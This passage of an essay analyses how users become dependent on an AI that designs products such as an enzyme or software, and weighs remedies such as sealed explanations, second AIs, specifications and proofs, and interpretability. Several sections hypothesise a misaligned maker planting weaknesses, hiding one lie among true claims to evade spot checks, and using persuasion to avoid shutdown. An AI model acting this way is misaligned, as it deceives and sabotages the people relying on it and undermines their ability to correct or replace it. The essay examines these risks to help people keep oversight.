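A customer can understand every program it owns and still depend on a supplier to make the next one. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a study of how AI is changing software engineering, calls this "software production lock-in". It develops when an organisation adapts how it makes software to a particular AI model or platform. The organisation's instructions, tests, stores of background information and staff skills may all suit that model, so it would have to rebuild them to switch to another.

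Schieferdecker distinguishes software production lock-in from two better-known kinds of dependence: having programs that run only on one company's platform, and renting computers from a provider that is hard to leave. In both cases, an organisation could still write new software for itself. An organisation with software production lock-in has lost some of that ability, because the model that writes its code is now part of how the organisation works.

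Schieferdecker makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how many organisations are in this position. Her remedies mostly aim to preserve a choice of suppliers through open standards, shared tests, tools that work with several models, and engineers who can judge the results. She doesn't ask organisations to do without outside suppliers.

Her distinction implies that explaining the enzyme would remove only some of the operators' dependence on the AI. If they understand the enzyme, they can revise it, but they may still need the AI to design one for a completely different pollutant. To do that themselves, they would need the general design method, which is the dangerous part.

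Falling prices could deepen this kind of dependence, whereas the danger in the example of the plant was a supplier that charged too much. If a revision costs almost nothing, an organisation has little reason to keep people who could make it themselves. Schieferdecker cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about nine to several hundred in a year, depending on the task.

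*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organisation might lose such people without noticing. Managers see an AI produce plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the skill needed to do it. They hire fewer beginners, so fewer people learn from experienced colleagues how the systems behave under stress. Output stays high, and the loss shows only when something unusual breaks. Rohde bases this account on other people's research and does not measure it directly. The warning plausibly applies to the treatment plant, where the enzyme would keep working while the last engineer who could have learned to modify it retired.

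### When the supply stops

Customers risk hold-up from a supplier that stays, but they also have a problem if the supplier leaves. The IRS recently had a similar problem with its own staff. In February 2025 its technology department lost 450 employees to workforce cuts. The next month the agency put 48 senior technology staff on leave, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). By the end of the year the department had lost 31 percent of its people, the trade publication MeriTalk reports.

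Before the 2026 tax season, a deputy inspector general wrote to the head of the IRS that these losses might leave the agency unable to update its systems for processing tax returns. The updates were urgent because Congress had just changed the tax law. The IRS still had its old programs, undamaged, and they could have calculated the previous year's taxes.

The IRS case shows how quickly a decision made for other reasons can threaten an organisation's ability to revise software that still runs. It doesn't show that the IRS lost the people who understood the Master File. The inspector general's office describes the 48 on leave as mostly non-technical, and neither report gives the number of others who maintained old systems. Some of the problem may have been too much work for too few people.

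Customers can lose access to an AI in the same way. Its developer may withdraw it or go out of business, or a government may forbid its use. Customers may also discover that the AI is misaligned, a concern that applies only to a maker they don't fully trust. They would then need to stop using it at once, and they would want to re-examine everything it had made for them. If they had only unexplained deliverables, they would have to do this without the one system that could explain how they worked.

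Turning the maker off therefore means switching to something else, and users would have to do this just when they had evidence that the maker was misaligned. If switching is hard enough, they may be tempted to doubt that evidence, or to keep the maker running until somebody finds a substitute. The literature on oracles already includes the worry that people might not dare to turn off an AI that had become too important. Explanations make the maker easier to turn off, and this benefit, like the plant's saving in the earlier example, doesn't depend on anyone ever having to do it.

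*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about society as a whole. It argues that handing work to AI does not in itself take control away from people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger comes when people can no longer realistically use these to take the work back. A society with thousands of unexplained deliverables would still have the legal right to replace the AI that made them, but doing so might no longer be practical.

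### How far the comparison with vendors goes

A software company that exploits its customers wants their money, and this makes its behaviour fairly predictable. It won't raise its price so high that they would leave. They can read the price on the invoice and decide whether to pay. If the company breaks its contract, they can sue, and if it treats them badly, other buyers may hear about it and go to a competitor.

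A misaligned AI might want access or a chance for sabotage instead of money, and the formula for the highest price doesn't help in that case. Users can compare $50,000 with the cost of leaving, but not if they don't know what they are giving up. The AI might not even ask for what it wants, since it could make every revision promptly and cheaply and use the revisions to get it.

Courts offer little protection against this, since nobody can usefully sue an AI. People can sue the company that runs it, which gives the company a reason to watch for misbehaviour, but the company may not understand the enzyme any better than the operators do. The company also has a financial interest in keeping the operators as customers, which adds ordinary commercial lock-in to the more dangerous dependence on the AI.

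Competition between AI systems might help more. If several independent systems could revise the same enzyme, the operators would not depend on any one of them and could ask one to look for traps in another's work. This would help less if the systems were not fully independent. Models that learned from similar data, or from each other's outputs, might share the same faults, and very capable ones might find ways to cooperate. The operators would also still depend on AI, though no longer on a single maker.

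Business customers can also use source-code escrow. The vendor deposits its code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. If Naur is right, this protection is weaker than it looks, because a customer who receives the code still lacks the theory behind it.

The operators already have the whole sequence, so they don't need that kind of deposit. They could, however, ask the maker for an explanation and deposit it unread, to be opened only if they lose the maker or have to give it up. Until then, the method would not spread and the maker would have no readers to persuade. But nobody could check a sealed explanation, and the maker would know that. If the operators opened it because the maker had proved misaligned, they would be relying on an untested document from a system they had just stopped trusting. A trusted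 laboratory could test a few parts before sealing the rest, though its staff would learn some of the method.

The comparison with vendors supports part of the case well. Users who can't leave a supplier are in a weak position whatever the supplier wants, and an explanation strengthens their position. The points about prices, contracts and reputation apply poorly to AI systems, so the fact that a maker charges little and never complains doesn't show that it is safe to depend on.

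### Can people rely on the explanation?

If the AI that made the enzyme may be misaligned, its explanation may mislead people as easily as the enzyme may harm them. The explanation could be false, or it could be true but leave out a crucial fact, such as a weakness that appears in cold water. Even a well-meaning AI might give a convincing explanation that has little to do with why the enzyme works.

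People are not good at judging how well they understand something. Schieferdecker cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which people who used an AI assistant for security-related programming wrote less secure code than people who did not, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Operators can likewise find an explanation clear and satisfying because of its style, even if they have learned little about the enzyme.

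The operators can find out more by using the explanation. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a change at one position in the sequence will let the enzyme accept a larger pollutant, and a change at another will stop it working altogether. The operators can make both versions in a laboratory and test them. They can do better still by choosing a pollutant the maker has never heard of, designing a revision with only the explanation as a guide, and testing the result. This is close to Naur's standard, which was that people have the theory of a program when they can respond well to new demands on it.

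The operators can't run this kind of test on a deliverable that comes without an explanation. They can check whether the enzyme works under conditions they think of, but they have no claims about how it works to compare with the results. An explanation gives them many such claims, and testing each one could reveal an error or a lie by the maker.

Such checks work much better against an explanation with many false claims than against one with a single planted lie. Suppose an explanation makes 200 separate claims and the operators test 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 are false, the chance that they test at least one false claim is about 89 percent. If only one is false, the chance is 10 percent, and they would need to test 190 claims to raise it to 95 percent. A maker that wanted to deceive the operators would therefore do best to tell the truth in nearly every claim.

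How the operators use the explanation therefore matters. If it makes a false claim about how to improve the enzyme, the operators will usually discover the error, because they will act on the claim and the new version won't work. A false claim that some part of the enzyme is harmless and needs no testing is much more dangerous, because operators who believe it won't run the test that would have disproved it. They can safely try the maker's suggestions as long as they never rely on it to decide what to leave unchecked.

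The risk of persuasion remains, and it was the reason for preferring short answers. The operators could test every technical claim, find them all correct, and then trust the maker more in matters where they can't test it. They could lower this risk by having people who make no decisions about the AI reduce the explanation to a plain list of claims. The list would be less pleasant to read and probably harder to learn from, and Naur would doubt that it conveyed the theory. But the operators could test each item without reading the maker's own words.

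## The case for maintaining the product without going back to its maker

The operators can also accept the sequence without the explanation and decide never to ask the maker about this enzyme again. This prevents any dangerous method from spreading and gives a misaligned maker only one chance to do harm. But when the factory upstream changes its chemical, somebody still has to work out a new enzyme.

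Operators could have a second AI maintain the product, open a sealed explanation, use variants they ordered in advance, or call on a few cleared experts. They could also write a specification precise enough to test any replacement. Some of these options bring back part of the risk the operators wanted to avoid. For instance, a sealed explanation and a group of experts both require the maker to explain its method once.

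### A second AI that people trust more

The operators could give the enzyme's sequence to a different AI, probably a less capable one that they have better reasons to trust, and ask it to adapt the enzyme to the new pollutant. They could do this without telling the maker about the pollutant.

Stefano Maffulli argues in All Things Open's *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft* that AI already lets people maintain software without relying on its maker. "Claude is more liberating than the GNU GPL," he writes. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program under it to supply the source code, so that users can change the program. Maffulli points out that this right meant little to people who could neither program nor afford to hire a programmer. If a program's maintainer walked away, they were stranded. Now they can tell a coding assistant what they want changed.

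One of Maffulli's examples is chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had an AI agent rewrite it from scratch. Maffulli says this took a weekend, while Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, says it took about five working days. The new version passed the same test suite, according to *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (2026), and an analysis that Hatta cites found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. So an AI can replace a whole product quickly. But Blanchard had maintained chardet for 13 years and had tests to show when the new code behaved like the old, while the operators have only their sequence and no such experience.

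Hatta agrees that changing code now takes less skill, but thinks Maffulli's users have exchanged one dependence for another. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the company can change the model, withdraw it, refuse certain changes, keep copies of the users' code, or insert behaviour that the users can't detect. Maffulli partly concedes this in a postscript, writing that open-source code generators would be "a lot better", and admits in another that AI-generated code may not last.

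Hatta doesn't think publishing a model is enough either, because nobody can audit a trillion numbers by reading them, and someone may have tampered with the training data. Hatta wants developers to make training reproducible, so that outsiders who start from the same declared inputs get exactly the same model. Researchers have done this for six open-source models and one commercial one, but the cost of retraining makes it much harder for large language models. Reproducibility also wouldn't resolve the operators' main worry, because it could show that the declared inputs produced the model, but not that the model is aligned.

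Still, the operators can accept a new dependence if the new supplier is safer than the old one. Their bigger problem is likely to be capability. People often trust a model more because it is weaker, and a weaker model may not be able to adapt the enzyme. But adapting a working enzyme may be easier than inventing one, much as Hatta considers rewriting a program easier for current models than writing a new one. While the enzyme still works, the operators can give the second AI a practice pollutant and test its revision in a laboratory. If the revision fails, they have time to make other plans.

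Even a successful revision could leave in place a weakness that the maker had planted elsewhere in the enzyme, because the second AI might change only the part that binds the pollutant. An AI that can redesign enzymes also has the dangerous know-how, so whoever runs it has to control who may use it and for what.

### A sealed explanation

The operators could leave the explanation unread with a third party, as in source-code escrow, if they could find a way to check it.

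With software, the escrow agent can check the deposit without understanding it. Hatta describes reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The agent builds the program from the deposited code, and if the result matches the program the customer is using, the deposit is genuine.

The operators could try something similar by asking for the design method as a program instead of an essay. The agent would run it on an isolated computer and check whether it produces the enzyme's sequence. A dishonest maker could pass this test with a program that just prints the sequence, so the agent should also enter a pollutant that the maker has never heard of and have a laboratory test the result. If the result works, the agent would know that the method works on at least one new case, without anyone having read it.

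This costs more than locking a document in a safe, and the agent holds something well worth stealing. The operators could encrypt it and divide the key among five people so that any three can open it. One thief would then get nothing, and the operators still could open it if two keyholders died or refused.

The seal is most likely to fail when the keyholders are under pressure. When the enzyme stops working and a city needs clean water, they will find it hard to refuse to open the explanation, even if a slower solution exists. Once they open it, the seal has only delayed the spread of the know-how, but the delay can be very valuable if people use it to develop defences or to train a second AI to do the maintenance.

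### Ordering the variants in advance

The operators can foresee some of the changes. They know that the river gets colder in winter, and they can ask the factory which other chemicals it might use. When they first ask for the enzyme, they could list 20 compounds and three temperature ranges, and request a sequence for each of the 60 combinations. They would store the sequences and produce whichever enzyme they needed.

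Programmers do something similar when they put tax rates in a table that payroll staff can edit, so that a new rate doesn't require new code. For software, asking for adjustable parts is often better than asking for many versions of the program. An enzyme has fewer parts that are this easy to adjust.

A single large order is clearly safer in one way, because the maker has to commit to all 60 answers before it learns how the plant used any of them. If the operators return for one revision at a time, they tell the maker what went wrong, and perhaps what they tested and how much they trust it. A misaligned maker could use this information in its next answer.

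But 60 sequences carry about 78,000 bits, compared with 1,300 for one, which leaves more room for sabotage. The laboratory also has to test variants that the plant may never use. An expert who compares the sequences could see which positions change with which pollutant, and might reconstruct part of the method. The variants will probably be worse than later revisions would be, because the maker designs them without results from the plant.

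At some point, a new pollutant will also be missing from the list. Suppose each new pollutant has an 80 percent chance of being on it, regardless of whether the earlier ones were. The chance that the list covers five changes in a row is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With more than 14,000 PFAS in existence, 80 percent may be optimistic.

### A few people who may know

A national laboratory that knew the method could make the revisions for every plant. The operators would then depend on people they could question, and a government could hold those people responsible.

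AI companies restrict dangerous capabilities to chosen groups in computer security as well as in biology. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws in software, to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The company expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, so the restriction only has to give defenders time to prepare. An enzyme-design method may need to stay restricted for much longer, since doctors can't protect people from a new toxin as quickly as developers can update software.

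The group also has to last as long as the enzyme. If Naur is right that the understanding of a program dies when its team breaks up, the laboratory has to keep training new people, and each of them will still know the method after leaving. If eight people share the work and each stays for four years, two new people will learn the method each year, for a total of 48 after twenty years, including the original eight. If each has a 1 percent chance of ever leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 38 percent.

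A smaller group would leak less but would be easier to lose in a reorganisation. A misaligned maker would also need to win over fewer people, and the plants would trust whatever those people told them. The laboratory could reduce that risk by having a second team test the maker's claims without communicating with the maker.

### A specification and proofs

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a product must do. People who have a good one can replace a product without understanding it, because they can check whether a proposed replacement from a university, a rival company or a weaker AI meets the specification.

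For programs, the check can be a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which the maker supplies in a form that a computer can verify step by step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that users don't have to trust the proof's author. An AI may write nonsense, but the proof checker, a small program that experts have verified, will reject any invalid proof. Kleppmann is writing about AI systems that make mistakes, but the checker would also reject an invalid proof written to deceive. People can therefore know that a result is true before they understand why.

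Such proofs used to be very expensive. Experts spent years proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

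The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. The team turned 239 of these tests into statements that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A misaligned maker could hardly use the proofs to persuade anyone, because nobody will read 180 million lines.

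Even a library proven never to crash can give the wrong answer to every question or secretly copy a user's password into its output. Claude went further with one library, proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to the published specification.

The proofs are also about a simplified computer, which runs one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. That limit may not last long, because a week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary kind of x86 Linux program.

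Faster proof-writing doesn't help if the specification is wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications are now the hard part, though they write for a company that sells verification. They describe a test in which researchers asked an AI tool to translate into formal language the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

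Such errors are not rare. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The computer accepted 89.5 percent of them, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. When AI systems wrote specifications for programs, other AI systems that judged the specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

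A misaligned maker could write a faulty specification on purpose. The users, or a system they trust, should therefore write the specification themselves and ask the maker only for the product and the proof. Anthropic's project came fairly close to this by deriving its statements from existing tests.

The operators can't get a proof like this for their enzyme, because nobody can describe the chemistry of a river exactly enough. They can still write a specification and test the enzyme against it. They might require that it remove 95 percent of the pollutant within a day, at any temperature from 5 to 25 degrees, without producing certain by-products. An enzyme with a planted weakness could pass if the weakness appeared only under conditions that nobody thought to list.

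Somebody also has to design the replacement. A specification can't do that, but it can make it safer to accept a design from a source the operators don't fully trust, including the maker. If people could specify and check everything that mattered about a product, they would have much less reason to avoid going back to its maker.

### Reading the knowledge out of the model

People might also be able to get the know-how without asking the maker. Training stores an AI's skill in its weights, which are billions of numbers, and researchers can study how the system uses them. The AI researcher Chris Olah has suggested that people use machine learning like a microscope, to learn about the world, instead of building systems that act in it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes this idea, called *microscope AI*. For the enzyme, researchers would examine the maker, or a smaller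 model with the same skill, to find out what it has learned about how an enzyme's sequence determines which chemicals it can break down.

The attraction is that the maker can't easily adapt its weights to a particular reader, as it can an explanation.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. Even the first step is difficult, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks can also solve problems in surprising ways. Researchers found that a small network did a simple form of addition using a Fourier transform, a technique for analysing waves, where a person would carry digits. Sharkey and colleagues hope that models which predict protein structures will teach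 people something about how proteins fold, but they say that the field is still far from most of its goals.

Microscope AI still risks spreading know-how. If researchers succeed, they learn the design method and can leak it just as if the maker had explained it. They are less exposed to the maker because they don't have to rely on its account, but they need access to the weights, which AI companies often keep secret.

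In a later comment on evhub's post, Daniel Filan doubted that the approach had taught anyone anything about the board game go. Human players had learned a lot from the moves that strong go programs recommended, but Filan knew of nothing new that anyone had learned about go by looking inside those programs.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A later chess study produced the kind of evidence that Filan was missing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

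When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers *z*, at each position in the continuation it preferred and in one it judged worse. They then looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at every step *t*:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

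Here *z*⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ from the worse one. If something in the preferred plan consistently raises the score, *v* may represent the idea behind that plan. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because those concepts fitted human games too well to count as new, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

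Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
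| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent correct. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, that small weakness made it worth giving up the queen several moves later.

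The study had four players, and Schut and colleagues call its result a proof of concept. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. The lesson may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, although the researchers think players this experienced already do so.

The players didn't learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. AlphaZero's move gained space but left it a pawn down, and the grandmaster rejected the move because the opponent could try to keep the extra pawn. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

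The experiment shows that top experts can probably learn something from a machine without a verbal explanation. But it is only partly an example of microscope AI, because the researchers used AlphaZero's internals only to choose the puzzles. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's output, the continuations it had calculated. If a misaligned maker supplied the worked examples for a lesson on enzymes, it could choose misleading ones. The enzyme researchers would have to replace them with results from their own laboratory, where testing one variant takes far longer than trying a move on a chessboard.

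## How often a product has to be revised

The operators need a second AI, a sealed explanation or a laboratory of cleared experts only if the enzyme has to change. If it never does, they query the maker once and their dependence on it does them no harm. They can't know in advance whether the enzyme will have to change, but experience with other products gives them some idea of how many revisions to expect.

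### Why a working product needs changes

Belady and Lehman noted in *A model of large program development* (1976) that programs don't wear out as machines do, but still need continuous repair and improvement. Hardware changes, companies see new business opportunities, and there are always faults to fix.

The enzyme could need changes for similar reasons. The operators might find that one of its by-products corrodes the pipes, or the factory upstream might switch chemicals. The enzyme might also work so well that the city asks for a version that treats landfill runoff, which could lead to another query.

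Some products also have to be revised because their targets adapt to them. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, and criminals rewrite their malware when antivirus software starts to catch it. Even a good antibiotic tends to lose effectiveness faster the more doctors prescribe it, because heavier use favours the bacteria that survive it. A good enzyme may last for decades in a factory because nothing there adapts to defeat it.

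A more capable maker could deliver products with fewer faults, but it couldn't stop the factory from changing chemicals or bacteria from evolving.

### Lehman's laws of software evolution

The best-known account of why software keeps changing comes from Meir Lehman, who studied programming at IBM in 1969. In 1974 he proposed three "laws of software evolution", based on a single operating system, and by 1996 he had eight. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews the laws' history and the attempts to test them.

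Lehman came to apply the laws only to what he called E-type programs, which carry out some activity in the real world, such as running a payroll. The world changes, so the program has to change too. He contrasted them with S-type programs, which only have to meet a fixed specification and are finished once they do. P-type programs fall in between. They approximate the answer to a problem that people can state exactly but can't solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as finding the shortest route through a thousand towns. The problem stays the same, but people may find better ways to approximate the answer.

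The table lists the laws in their 1996 form, reworded, with the results of nine studies of open-source software that Herraiz and colleagues compare. The counts include partial results, and one study is counted both for and against the fifth law. Some studies didn't test every law.

| Law | What it says about E-type programs | Studies for | Studies against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | People must keep adapting the program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory | 9 | 0 |
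| 2. Increasing complexity | Changes make the program harder to change, unless people work to prevent it | 1 | 8 |
| 3. Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how the program evolves | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Organisational stability | The team's rate of work stays roughly constant | 2 | 7 |
| 5. Familiarity | The need to stay familiar with the program limits how fast it grows | 3 | 5 |
| 6. Continuing growth | People must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied | 9 | 0 |
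| 7. Declining quality | Quality seems to fall unless people adapt the program to its surroundings | 1 | 3 |
| 8. Feedback system | The program evolves through feedback at many levels | 1 | 1 |

The support for continuing change is weaker than a count of nine studies to none suggests. Most of the studies measured how much programs grew, which shows that people changed them but not that they had to. Herraiz and colleagues also say that a program that has stopped evolving can't count as E-type, which makes the law partly true by definition. A program that has done its job for twenty years without a change would be good evidence against the law, but researchers who study active projects would never come across one.

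The second law matters most to people who depend on a maker. If it were right, each revision would make the next one harder, so users without an explanation would become more dependent over time. The open-source results mostly contradict it. In Linux, the average complexity of a function fell because developers added many small functions. But those developers could read the code and discuss it with the people who wrote it. People with an unexplained deliverable are closer to the programmers who extended Naur's compiler without having its theory. After ten years of their additions, the compiler had lost its usefulness.

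Revisions also don't arrive at a steady pace. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) tracked open-source projects using entropy, a measure of how much information something contains. Entropy stayed mostly stable over some stretches of 200 recorded changes, but over some stretches of 50 it doubled and then dropped by 10 to 50 percent. Users who know that a program needs about ten revisions a decade may therefore need none for six years and then several in a month, perhaps just when they have become suspicious of the maker.

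### How much of the cost of software is maintenance

Organisations spend most of their software money on programs they already have. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) collects estimates from several decades. One study put maintenance at 67 percent of total software costs in 1979. A study of 487 organisations, published in 1981, found that maintenance took more than half of staff time. Another estimate put it at 75 percent of information systems budgets at Fortune 1000 companies in 1993. Two estimates, from 1990 and 2000, exceed 90 percent, but both come from magazine articles. *Software maintenance*, an IEEE overview, gives a range of 60 to 80 percent over a system's life.

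Newer figures from the US government are similar. For fiscal year 2025, 24 large federal agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 percent of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) still puts the share at about 80 percent. But these figures include running costs, such as electricity and technical support, which an agency pays even in a year when nobody changes the code.

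These percentages don't measure how many revisions a program needs. If a program costs $1 million to write and maintenance makes up 75 percent of its lifetime cost, the owner will spend $3 million on maintenance. That could pay for three large revisions or three hundred small ones. The older estimates also come from a time when people wrote nearly all code by hand. AI makes each revision cheaper, which could reduce maintenance's share of the cost, but owners may respond by asking for many more revisions. Exposure depends more on the number of queries than on their price.

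Koskinen cites a figure of about 75 percent for the share of maintenance spending that went on enhancements, which include adapting programs to new conditions, so even flawless programs would have needed most of the work. Koskinen also cites studies from 1983 and 1984 which found that maintainers spent about half their time trying to understand the code. A good explanation could save much of that time, and people who receive only the code would probably need longer to understand it.

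### From theorems to antivirus software

Products differ greatly in how often they need revision. The table compares six products over thirty years. The rows for the antibiotic, the enzyme and the antivirus software are based on rough assumptions.

| Product | What forces a revision | Revisions in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly proved theorem | Nothing | 0 |
| An antibiotic | Bacteria evolve resistance | 1 to 15 |
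| The plant's enzyme, with a new pollutant every three years | Factories switch chemicals | 10 |
| A payroll program | Governments change tax rates and rules | At least 30 |
| A seasonal influenza vaccine | Viruses evolve | Up to 60 |
| Antivirus software, with three updates a day | Criminals write new malware | About 33,000 |

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers has not needed revision in about 2,300 years. Mathematicians may want a stronger theorem, but the old one stays true. People can therefore accept an unexplained proof from an AI without depending on the AI afterwards, as long as they can check the proof.

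The time before resistance to an antibiotic appears varies widely. Doctors found bacteria resistant to methicillin within about two years of its introduction around 1960. Vancomycin came into use in 1958, and resistance took about three decades to become a serious problem in hospitals. The range in the table assumes that chemists have to modify the molecule each time resistance appears. An AI might design a drug that is harder for bacteria to become resistant to, but nobody could be sure how long it would stay effective.

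WHO brings experts together twice a year, once for each hemisphere's next influenza season, to examine how the circulating viruses have changed and recommend which strains the vaccine should contain (WHO, 2026). Regulators and manufacturers then use the recommendations to develop, produce and license the vaccine.

A review doesn't always lead to a change. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2024) and its successors of September 2025 and February 2026 each list three components, two for influenza A and one for influenza B. Over those 17 months, the H3N2 component of influenza A changed twice and the other two changed once each. The influenza B strain on the first two lists dated from 2021, so one component can last for years while another needs replacing almost every season.

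These frequent revisions don't make the world dependent on one supplier, because manufacturers already know how to make a vaccine from a new strain. The WHO experts also consider whether to prepare candidate vaccine viruses against animal influenza in case of a pandemic, much as the operators might order enzyme variants in advance. If an AI had invented the vaccine and only that AI could update the strains, health authorities would have to query it every six months and would have little time to test each answer before the season began.

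Antivirus software changes so often that checking every update thoroughly is impractical. Companies commonly release new detection rules several times a day, and a customer who spends a month testing them has no protection against that month's new malware. If an untrusted AI had written the software and only that AI could write new rules, the customer would depend on it almost continuously. However, people or weaker tools may be able to write the rules easily, much as payroll staff can edit a table of tax rates.

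### How NASA redesigned an antenna in a month

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission flew a computer-designed antenna that had to be revised before launch. The mission sent three small satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, to study the Earth's magnetosphere. They needed compact antennas that could send and receive over a wide range of angles, which are hard to design by hand.

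The antenna's first requirements were based on a very elongated orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical and all the way around the satellite. It also had to reflect very little power back into the transmitter.

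The team used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that starts with random designs, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next generation. Each design was a set of instructions for building one arm out of wire: add a piece of this length, turn by this angle, add another. The program copied the arm three times to make an antenna with four identical arms, simulated how it would perform, and calculated a score

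*F* = *V* × *G* × *O*

where *V* penalises reflected power, *G* measures how far the signal falls short of its target, and *O* counts the angles at which it is too weak. Lower scores are better. The initial design took about 10 hours on 120 personal computers, according to SpaceNews, and the program examined millions of candidates. The best ones looked like bent paper clips, and no engineer had chosen the bends.

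During flight-qualification testing, NASA changed the launch plans, which put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work from directly overhead down to 40 degrees from the vertical, with a signal about a third as strong as the ideal antenna's. The first design couldn't do this because its four arms were identical and evenly spaced, so their signals cancelled out directly overhead.

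The engineers told the program to search for antennas with a single arm instead, and ruled out branching wires, which had been difficult to build accurately. They also changed the score. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the team replaced *O* with a term that penalised uneven signals around the antenna. They rewrote *G* so that each angle could have its own target and minimum. At most angles the target was 2 decibels above the ideal antenna and the minimum was 0. A design that reached 1 decibel got a penalty of 1, while one that reached −1 got a penalty of 5, because every decibel below the minimum counted three times. The program multiplied each penalty by a weight for that angle.

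Within a month of the change, the team had modified the program, evolved a new antenna and built a prototype. It passed its tests at a NASA centre and on 22 March 2006 became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally.

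Linden and colleagues don't mention anyone trying to adapt the first antenna by hand. Small adjustments that kept all four arms identical would not have helped, because the symmetry caused the gap overhead. An engineer could have bent the arms differently from one another, but finding a shape that still met all the other requirements would have been closer to designing a new antenna than to repairing the old one.

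The engineers understood why the four-arm design failed and knew the program well enough to tell it what to do instead, so they didn't need an explanation of every bend in the wire. For this revision, knowing the design method was far more useful than knowing the product.

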